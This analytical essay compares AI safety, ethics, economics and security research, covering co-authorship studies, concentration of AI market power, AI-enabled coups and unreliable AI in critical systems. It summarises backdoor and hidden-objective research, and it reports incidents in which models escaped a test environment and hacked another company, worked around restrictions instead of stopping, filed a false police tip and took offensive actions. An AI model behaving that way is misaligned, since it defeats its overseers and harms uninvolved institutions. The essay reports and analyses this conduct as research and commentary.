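The average similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year has risen over time. To find out which field was moving, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared each year's papers in one field with the average of all the papers in the other. Only the safety papers had moved closer to the other field's average.

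They caution that AI writing tools may account for part of the recent increase, because these tools make scientific prose more uniform. The tools would presumably affect both fields, so they do not easily explain why only safety papers moved, unless chatbots write more like ethics researchers. Limiting the comparison to papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would remove this problem.

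A change of subject could also have caused the drift. Many older safety papers are about agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, while newer ones are often about language models, which ethics researchers also study. Two abstracts about chatbots may have similar embeddings even if one is about racial bias and the other about deception. Similarity also doesn't imply agreement. The pause letter and the reply from Gebru and colleagues would probably score as very similar because they discuss the same things.

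### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of subject matter. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. Only 609 (9.5%) were mixed.

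That percentage depends heavily on the choice of keywords. In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Roytburg and Miller list "interpretability" and "testing" as safety terms and "transparency" and "misinformation" as ethics terms. An ordinary ethics paper about testing a hiring program for racial bias could therefore count as mixed. A paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could count as pure safety if its only keyword were "explainability". In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. The model removed irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which of the three labels each remaining paper received.

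Their main result is that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same group. A link connects two people who have written a paper together, and the share of links within groups measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. For safety researchers, 73.5% of links were with other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers.

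By these figures, about 47 of every 100 co-authorship links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. About 83 links therefore stay within one field, compared with about 51 if people chose co-authors without regard to field. This looks like strong evidence of separation.

### How strong the evidence for a schism is

Roytburg and Miller call this separation a "schism", and write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Their classification contradicts that description, because it labels 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. An author who has written one paper on jailbreaks and another on gender bias counts as mixed even if neither paper does. Many researchers apparently move between the fields from one paper to the next, although unreliable keywords may inflate their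 number.

The 17 cross-field links in every 100 must involve mixed authors. If someone who had written only safety papers wrote one with someone who had written only ethics papers, the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side when they calculated homophily, so the 83.1% reflects which field people lean toward.

The method also builds some homophily into the result, because it labels authors by their papers, and two people who have written only with each other always receive the same label. A fairer test would label each author using only papers written without the co-author in question. The true figure is probably lower than 83.1% but could still be well above 51%.

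Roytburg and Miller's second argument is that the link between the two fields depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. For comparison, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random without changing the network, and the top 1% were then on 52.9% of the chains between the two arbitrary groups. When they instead kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who had worked with whom, the share was 38.3%.

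So the division between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points of the 58.0%. The difference is statistically significant, but well-connected authors would provide most of the connections between almost any two groups in this network. Safety research alone shows a similar pattern. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science doctoral students, maps the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers. Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connected others. If safety research itself depends this much on a few people, a similar dependence between safety and ethics is not a sign of a schism.

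Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But removing the top 100 removes the whole top 1%, and the share also falls to zero in both randomised networks. The share of paths through the top 5% falls less in the real network, from 88.1% to 81.8%, than it does when the labels are shuffled, from 86.4% to 77.5%.

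Their third test asks what percentage of pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors can connect:

| Maximum steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of cross-field pairs of researchers are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if field labels were random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant. Ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to everyone, including one another, perhaps because they work in smaller teams.

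The network data support the conclusion that researchers prefer co-authors from their own field, though the size of that preference is uncertain. The data do not support the view that there are two isolated communities connected by only a few fragile links.

### Fields and papers that the studies leave out

The two studies cannot show whether security researchers share priorities with the other communities or work with them, because neither treats security as a separate field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put most attacks on AI systems on their safety list. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety, and only 112 of the 6,442 papers in their sample came from the security conference.

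Neither study searched economics journals or NBER working papers, so the 15 papers on wages and job losses are not evidence of how much economists write about the subject.

Both studies also miss some work on safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, ethics papers from law and philosophy journals, and "sociotechnical AI safety". One would expect to find overlap in that last area, since it brings social science into safety research. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, which contain much of the newest safety research. If an economist and a security researcher co-wrote a paper about the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks, it would probably appear in neither dataset.

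## Concentration of power

Researchers in all four communities have written about AI and the concentration of power, which Saeri and colleagues' panel placed among its five most severe risks. Economists mostly worry about markets with few sellers, ethics researchers about companies that the public cannot hold to account, and safety researchers about a small group that could overthrow a government. One danger could lead to another, because a company that dominates a market gains money and political influence, and its systems might one day do the work of an army. But the evidence for market power is much stronger than the evidence for AI-backed coups.

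### Economies of scale

The economic argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the fact that a general-purpose model costs a great deal to train but little to serve to one more customer. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve. To recover its costs in the first year, a developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $120, while one with 100 million has to charge only $30. The larger developer can therefore charge a price that would ruin the smaller one.

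Rising training costs also limit how many developers can stay in business. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up with the best, at most six can break even. If that surplus doubles while the cost of keeping up triples, at most four can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading systems has roughly tripled every year. They do not know whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

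Data and skilled staff reinforce the advantage of size. Google and Meta can train models on material from their own platforms, while many websites now block other companies' data-collecting programs. Researchers prefer to work where there is more computing power. Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one faster and so pulls further ahead. On the other hand, network effects, which helped create the social media giants, are weak here. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

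So far the market for models has not developed as this argument predicts. In 2023, an earlier version of the paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found a strong tendency towards concentration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals at the time, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, users could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time.

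More recent figures come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who compares the industries that AI depends on by means of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, one squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

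| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of its companies' squared percentage shares, exceeds 1,800. Neither AI models nor cloud computing qualifies. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) nevertheless describes cloud computing as a cartel, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 65% of it. Three companies can hold that much of a market without pushing it over the threshold, since equal shares would contribute only about 1,410 points (3 × 21.7²). The threshold helps authorities decide which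 mergers to examine, but it doesn't show whether three companies have too much influence over public life.

The market for models is therefore a weak example of concentration in 2026, but this is only modest evidence against the feedback loop. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, with little sign of it beforehand in market shares.

### Control of what others depend on

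A company can also gain power by owning something its competitors need. This is the main concern of Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) in *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They think the public debate about ChatGPT should focus less on whether the product is useful and more on whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society.

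*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute's chapter in the report, explains how the dependence arises. A developer without enough data centres has to rent them, and a cloud company can offer cheap computing in return for a share of the proceeds. Under the terms that applied in early 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. The large cloud companies also own much of the software through which models reach users, such as office programs and search engines. They therefore stand to profit whichever developer makes the best model.

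Parts of this account are out of date. Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses even in sight, but the leading developers now take in billions of dollars a quarter. According to press reports from April 2026, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is also no longer exclusive. OpenAI now distributes models through Google's cloud too. A developer that can choose among several cloud companies has more bargaining power than one tied to a single company, though it still needs one of them. According to Jacobin, most companies and even states that tried to do without the three largest cloud companies gave up because of the cost and the fear of falling behind.

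Those press reports come from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed map of these relationships. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract ties between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The best-connected 10% of companies account for 80% of the ties between companies, and for 86% in chips and computing. Google, Amazon and Nvidia each supply more than 1,000 other organisations, directly or through one intermediary. But the map counts ties regardless of their monetary value, so a trial subscription can count as much as a billion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues also began their search from 36 model developers, which inflates those companies' prominence.

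Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures do not all support this. Since the end of 2023, ties have become more unequally distributed by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and the top 10% of companies have gained share. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, which by the paper's definition means a more even distribution. All three figures would rise if many small companies with one or two ties had joined the network while the group of large companies had also grown, and the data fit this description better than that of a shrinking elite.

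The evidence of dependence is strongest for physical inputs. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does nearly 90% of the packaging that AI chips require. Akimitsu argues that a rise in the price of such an input would matter little, because it is a small part of the final cost, but that losing the supply would stop production. Competition authorities in the United States can do little about this dependence because the suppliers are abroad or under state control, so governments use export licences and subsidies instead. States therefore hold much of the power over chips, which is missing from the usual account of a few Californian companies with too much power.

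States are also dependent. In Cen and colleagues' network, American federal agencies and the military are among the organisations furthest downstream, meaning they mostly receive AI products and seldom supply them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about a private supplier's influence over a system the military relies on.

### Rule without soldiers or officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove one of the oldest checks on rulers, the ability of their subordinates to refuse orders. Anyone who wants to seize a country, or keep hold of one illegally, needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems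 could fight, police and administer, a leader would need to persuade fewer people, and a few conspirators might succeed even in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make this more likely. A head of government might openly commission military and administrative systems that obey no one else. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The forum post *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* applies the third concern to Mythos, an Anthropic model. It draws on a scenario from the Forethought report in which conspirators hack a country's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others, to tip a constitutional crisis in their favour.

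Security researchers approach secret loyalties through their long study of backdoors, hidden functions that someone with access to a system plants for later use. A secretly loyal model would be a backdoor with a political purpose. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared and then to misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. These experiments make secret loyalties plausible and also suggest that inspectors can find some of them if companies grant that access. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, or a model able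 to carry out a long conspiracy undetected.

Other parts of the argument have less support. No one has staged a coup with AI, and armies and ministries still depend on people. The condition closest to being met is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, according to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered the attack, so it is not evidence of anyone's ambitions, but it does show that a company can possess a powerful hacking tool before the public knows the tool exists.

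The coup argument also depends on the plotters having much better AI than their opponents. If the courts, the opposition and rival ministries had comparable systems, they could use them to detect a plot and defend their networks. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop would give one group a large and lasting lead, so economists and safety researchers both have reason to find out whether AI that helps to build AI lets the leader widen its lead. A similar argument about refusal applies to workers, who lose the power to strike if an employer can do without them.

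### Influence over regulators

Companies that gain power in any of these ways can use it to weaken the rules that would limit them. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which then protects its market position. Brennan and colleagues write that AI companies present regulation as the enemy of innovation and use the race with China to argue for subsidies and against scrutiny.

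Such lobbying is easy to document, but its effect is hard to show, because a government might have chosen light regulation anyway. The record of competition enforcement is mixed. Brennan and colleagues were encouraged by an American ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. The government then asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 the judge refused, partly because AI chatbots had become a competitive threat to Google. Two months later Meta won the competition case against it. But in October 2025 the British competition authority gave Google a special status that allows stricter rules for its search business, including its AI summaries. The largest companies have evidently not captured every regulator, though they have often avoided the penalties that would have hurt them most.

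### Licensing or openness

The Delphi panel rated an AI race about as severe as power centralisation, and measures against one can make the other worse. The clearest case is licensing, under which a developer would have to pass safety tests and then get a government's permission to train or release its most capable models.

The best argument for licensing and for limits on open-weight models is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a model turns out to be good at designing weapons, its developer cannot fix the downloaded copies, and users can remove their safeguards. A regulator can also inspect five licensed companies far more easily than five thousand anonymous users. Keeping weights and training methods secret helps too, because it makes them harder for criminals and hostile governments to obtain and misuse.

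But the cost of a licence burdens newcomers most. If compliance costs $50 million, that is 0.5% of a $10 billion budget and half of a $100 million budget. This expense adds to the fixed costs that already favour large developers. A government that grants licences also gains power over the companies that need them. A rule that restricts the most capable systems to a few approved holders creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, so even someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to hesitate about licensing.

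Korinek and Vipra give an economic argument for open release. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so society gains most when the price is close to zero and anyone can build on the model. A hospital that runs its own copy does not lose it when a supplier raises prices or withdraws access. Outsiders can also examine an open model's parameters. The one team that failed in Marks and colleagues' experiment could not do this.

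However, open models reduce dependence less than they seem to. People still need chips to run them, and the AI Now Institute argues that even the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek left the cloud companies' dominance intact, although its release in January 2025 sent Nvidia's shares down nearly 17%. The supply of open models also depends on their makers' interests. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and its licence did not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Korinek and Vipra themselves warn that releasing highly capable models may become unsafe.

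Antitrust has a similar drawback, because blocking mergers or breaking up companies limits each company's power but leaves more competitors with a reason to hurry. Competition law can also make it risky for rivals to agree to delay a dangerous model.

How someone weighs these considerations depends largely on how much more harm people could do with an open model than with a search engine or an older model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the marginal risk and found too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. Models have improved so much since then that even reassuring results from 2024 would be weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

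Some proposals try to serve both aims. Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard their models closely and submit to audits for secret loyalties, but also to share access to powerful capabilities among several independent parties. Korinek and Vipra suggest treating AI models somewhat like electricity. A developer could keep the weights to itself but would have to serve similar customers on the same terms, without favouring its own products. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before their competitors.

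Governments could also apply different rules to different markets. The danger of misuse comes mainly from the most capable models, whereas much of the concentration is in chips, cloud computing and the software that brings models to users. A government could license a few models and still enforce competition law strictly against the companies that supply the computing. These options do not resolve whether anyone should publish the weights of the most capable models. Compromise on that question is difficult because, even if access is shared, someone still decides who gets it.

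### Futerman's argument for a single cause

Days before the pause letter, Gideon Futerman argued in *We are fighting a shared battle* (posted as Deogin, 2023) that the dispute between ethics and safety does not matter politically, because all the major harms of AI come from concentrated power. On this view, harmful systems exist only because companies choose to build and deploy them, and the companies can do so because nobody with authority over them intervenes. Whether the models are "stochastic parrots" that merely imitate text or are close to superintelligence, Futerman writes, "it's the same processes and actors that ultimately generate the harm". Futerman therefore calls for the two camps to form a coalition to restrain the companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, through competition law, liability, control of computing power and, above all, limits on the research itself.

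Concentrated power cannot be the cause of every major harm, because some harms would remain if power were widely dispersed. A coup through exclusive access to AI would become much harder, but a fraudster could still clone voices with a downloaded model, perhaps more easily than before. A city council could still buy a biased program for assessing benefit claims from a small local firm. And if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a small cooperative could lose control of it just as a giant company could.

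Futerman could reply that the real problem is power without oversight, and the essay often puts it that way. This version is stronger, because the fraudster, the council and the cooperative all act unchecked. But it is different from a claim about concentration, since twenty unsupervised companies might do more damage than one that regulators watch closely. Someone who accepts it might support a licensed monopoly, which would alarm opponents of concentrated power.

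Futerman mentions militaries and governments but treats a few AI companies as the main source of danger. That choice of opponents also looks narrower now than in 2023. Akimitsu finds that the use of leading models is spread across about a dozen providers, and that chip suppliers and states control some of the tightest chokepoints. Restraining two of the AI companies would leave the others free to continue.

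Futerman takes hope from solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, because small and poorly funded coalitions delayed its development for a decade. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because AI already brings in large revenues and governments compete over the chips it needs. Few companies expected to get rich from solar geoengineering, and no great power considered it essential to national security.

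The argument still supports a more modest claim, that the same companies are involved in many of the harms that worry both camps and that some measures, such as liability and outside scrutiny, would help against several of them. Futerman's main remedy, slowing or stopping research into more capable models, requires more agreement than that. People who expect superintelligence to threaten everyone's life may gladly give up the medicines and convenience that better models would bring, while people who expect only biased decisions and unreliable text may prefer to keep those benefits and regulate how people use the models. To decide how much to give up, the coalition would have to return to the disagreement about what AI will be able to do, which Futerman hoped to set aside.

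## Unreliable AI in critical systems

Dependence on a few suppliers can be dangerous even if none of them abuses its power, because a mistake in one product can reach all its users at once. This matters most in critical systems such as hospitals, power grids, air traffic control, banks and benefit offices, which people cannot easily do without. Most AI errors in these systems do little harm, because someone notices them or little depends on the answer. A disaster usually takes several failures in a row.

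### How an error becomes a disaster

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in chest scans, then buys a scanner whose images are darker than those the system was trained on. The system starts to miss tumours but still reports high confidence, so the software that sends doubtful scans to a second doctor does not send these scans on. The radiologist has rarely seen the system make a mistake and signs the reports after a glance. Other software reads the reports and cancels the patients' follow-up appointments. If four hundred hospitals use the same system and buy the same scanner, they may all miss tumours for the same reason in the same month.

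In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were especially concerned about misplaced confidence, because people are unlikely to check an answer that the system presents as certain. In one of their examples, an AI system wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the power grid.

An operator's trust can cancel out an improvement in the technology. If a system gets 90% of 1,000 cases right and its operator catches nine in ten of the errors, ten errors get through. Ten also get through if a better system gets 99% right and the operator therefore stops checking. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel said that people gradually lose their suspicion of generative AI because it is nearly accurate, although it can still make very large errors.

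Officials may also trust a system from the start. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) describes a case in Britain, where journalists found that foreign students were paying other people to take their English exams. The testing company then used voice recognition to look for cheats, and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 "invalid" tests, about 340 to 10,200 of the accusations were false.

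A shared supplier can make AI systems fail together, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of a city's ten hospitals has a 1% chance that its AI system will fail on a given day. If the systems fail independently, a hospital will lose its system about every ten days, but the other nine can usually take its patients. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If the hospitals share one system, it will fail only about every hundred days, but all ten will lose it at once, and no other hospital in the city will be able to take their patients.

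In finance, a shared error can also reinforce itself. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists failures with wider economic effects among the dangers that AI could amplify in that sector. If ten banks use the same model to judge risk and it wrongly rates a sound bond as dangerous, they may all sell at once and push the price down, making the model appear correct.

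### Two earlier explanations

Two influential earlier accounts of why AI systems fail are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues in AI safety, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji and colleagues in AI ethics. Both set superintelligence aside. The first argues that people can discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, which tend to invite imprecise speculation. The second calls the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can become too capable.

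Amodei and colleagues trace their five problems to mistakes in design and training: a wrong objective, checks that take too many resources to make often, or poor training data. They propose measuring how well a system performs when conditions change, and whether its confidence falls when its performance does. A calibrated system is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. They suggest training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then checking its calibration on noisy or accented speech.

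They also discuss a way to estimate performance in new conditions from old data. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the frequency of an input *x* in the training data and *p*\*(*x*) its frequency in use. Each old example then receives the weight

*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

Suppose a hospital's AI system has an error rate of 12% on scans from portable scanners and 2% on scans from fixed ones. If 10% of its training scans were portable and 90% were fixed, its average error rate on them is 3%. For a clinic where half the scans are portable, weighting each portable scan by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each fixed scan by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 raises the estimated error rate to 7%.

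The method cannot help if the old data include no portable scans. It also assumes that the same image still implies the same diagnosis, which might stop being true when a new disease appears. Amodei and colleagues warn that this assumption cannot be tested, so a system that relies on it may fail without anyone noticing.

Raji and colleagues blame harm from unreliable AI on companies that build products carelessly and exaggerate what they can do, and on customers who buy them without testing them. They also criticise scholars and regulators for debating whether a product is fair or explainable before anyone has established that it works. The paper sorts 283 cases of harm from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks (such as recognising criminals by their faces), engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims.

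Raji and colleagues would test whether a product does what it is meant to do in the places where people use it. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had installed. Outside researchers tested it and found it poorly calibrated for other hospital settings. Amodei and colleagues would probably have wanted the same test, though they would have looked for the cause in the training data, while Raji and colleagues would have looked for it in the decision to sell the model.

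Raji and colleagues write, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They chose their cases because the systems had failed, so the cases cannot show how often failures occur. AI models have also improved enormously since then. Their complaint about customers who do not test what they buy is less dated, since a good model can still be unsuitable for a particular job.

Their argument seems to have reached the safety literature by 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that do not do what users expect, and it uses a taxonomy of "AI functionality issues" that is apparently theirs. The section also lists misleading advertising as a possible source of risk.

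### Why experts worry about overreliance but rate its severity low

The Delphi panel ranked overreliance eighth among its concerns but twentieth by severity. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Experts in other fields also hear stories about people who trust chatbots too much, and they could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 experts who said they knew the subject rated its severity. The study's public data might settle this. If the 111 chose overreliance as a concern as often as the other 161 did, outsiders' familiarity with it doesn't explain the gap.

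The severity scale probably matters more, because it leaves out the loss of skill or judgement. One panellist feared that critical judgement would erode unnoticed and be very hard to recover once institutions depended on AI. If a doctor can no longer read a scan without help, that does not count as harm on this scale, and patients may not be harmed until the system fails. Such a decline could also take longer than the five years the panel considered.

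Many small harms are also easy to underrate. Another panellist mentioned lawyers who had submitted briefs containing AI fabrications, and thought one such case could easily cost $10,000. Ten million such cases would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe.

Finally, overreliance often causes harm by letting other errors through. If a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, an expert could attribute the death to overreliance, false information or the system's lack of robustness, which the study treats as separate categories. The experts may have attributed many of the worst outcomes to the original error. Overreliance could therefore play a large role in disasters despite its low rating, and the experts did consider health care highly vulnerable to it.

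### Faults and attacks

The difference between an accidental fault and a deliberate attack matters a great deal for testing. If only one input in a billion makes a system fail, ordinary users may never enter it, but an attacker may search until they find it. Amodei and colleagues treated security as a separate topic. Raji and colleagues listed attacks and robustness faults as two ways a product can fail after release.

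The difference between a fault and an attack matters less to people who depend on the system. A hospital that loses its records needs paper forms and staff who know how to use them, whether a bad update or a criminal caused the loss, so security researchers often treat faults and attacks as one problem of dependence. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) applies this argument to a series of outages in November 2026. If routine maintenance can stop email, payroll, banking and air travel, attackers with AI can be expected to target the same fragile systems.

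Measures against attacks can cause faults. As Chicago's chief information officer, Goldstein used to delay software patches until other organisations had found out whether they broke anything. Goldstein thinks waiting is now too risky. In November the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to immediately repair flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites or go offline. People had found the flaws with the help of AI, and attackers were exploiting them within days.

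### The incidents of 2026

The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes the November outages. Microsoft traced its worldwide failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. A malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such ban in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its banking problems. The US government said there was no indication of an attack or of any link between the outages.

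In the Microsoft outage, many customers failed together because they share a supplier. Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage, so it is not evidence that AI is unreliable. The connection with AI is indirect, in that AI tools find flaws, organisations hurry to repair them, and the repairs sometimes break something else. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone, according to Goldstein, and the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA to this kind of patching. But the other causes Goldstein lists include a router installation and a disaster-recovery test, which have no obvious link to AI. In a survey Goldstein cites, 40% of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in basic IT systems, so some outages would probably have coincided anyway.

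*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes incidents in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

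While investigating incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so better calibration alone would not have prevented them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

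The incidents in Anthropic's October report are weak evidence that AI agents will cause disasters, since Anthropic called their impact minimal. They are better evidence that an agent with internet access can affect public institutions that never chose to use it. A police department that decides not to buy AI still has to deal with false reports from other people's systems.

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused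 its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Both findings can be true, because a car can be safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still handle an unusual road closure badly. Closures account for too few miles to affect the average much, and the freeway incidents would not have counted in the crash statistics because they caused no injuries. Waymo's figures are good evidence of fewer injuries in the conditions where the cars have mostly driven. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, because American traffic kills only slightly more than one person per 100 million miles.

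### Which remedies have support

No community opposes making critical systems more reliable, but each tends to emphasise different remedies:

| Remedy | Main supporters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and certification | Safety engineers, ethics researchers and safety researchers | Tests may miss the conditions that cause failures |
| Incident reporting | Safety engineers and ethics researchers | It comes after the first harm |
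| Liability | Economists and ethics researchers | A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns |
| Fallback systems | Security researchers and safety engineers | They are expensive, and staff lose practice |
| Refusing to deploy | Ethics researchers, and safety researchers for the most capable systems | People lose the benefits of systems that work |

Testing has the widest support. Safety engineers already rely on it, Raji and colleagues would adapt standards from aviation, cars and defence, and Amodei and colleagues want to stress-test models in conditions unlike their training data. But Goldstein warns that a supplier's certification is little evidence that its code would pass inspection by an AI model looking for flaws.

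Incident reports can reveal failures that tests missed. American transport investigators blamed fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars on missing safeguards, such as an alert when drivers take their hands off the wheel, and on the companies' poor safety culture. For most other AI products, Raji and colleagues had to rely on press coverage and a database that journalists helped compile. Requiring prompt incident reports would also address the Philadelphia police's complaint.

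The economic case for liability is that companies take too little care when other people bear the losses from their mistakes. Saeri and colleagues make this argument and also suggest compulsory insurance, which would help when a company is too small to pay for the damage it causes. For example, a company worth $1 billion could cover at most 2% of $50 billion in damage.

When Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts were unsure whether software counted as a product, and it was hard to say how much testing was enough, since no amount can guarantee that complex software has no bugs. Raji and colleagues argue that many AI failures are simpler cases in which the product could not do its basic job and nobody should have sold it. It can also be unclear who should pay. One of the Delphi panellists argued that firms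 which buy AI and ignore effective safeguards should be responsible for the harm that follows.

Fallback systems help against both faults and attacks. An aviation authority that loses its communications can simply keep aircraft on the ground, which is expensive but safe. An intensive care unit cannot stop work, so it needs a second way to operate and staff who practise it. Overreliance on AI is dangerous here because people forget how to do the work themselves. Amodei and colleagues propose that an AI system should act cautiously or ask a person for help when it meets something unfamiliar, though they concede that there may be no time to ask.

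Refusing to deploy a system is easiest to justify when it does not work, because, as Raji and colleagues point out, there are then no benefits to weigh against the harm. The decision is harder when a system makes mistakes, but fewer than the people it replaces. If Waymo's figures are right, banning its cars from cities would probably lead to more injuries. California's narrower ban keeps them off the roads where they had recently performed badly.

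Some safety researchers also want to withhold systems because they work well. An AI model that reliably breaks into hospital networks, for example, would pass a test of whether it works as its maker promised. Ethics and safety researchers may therefore both support letting governments block AI products but disagree about which ones.

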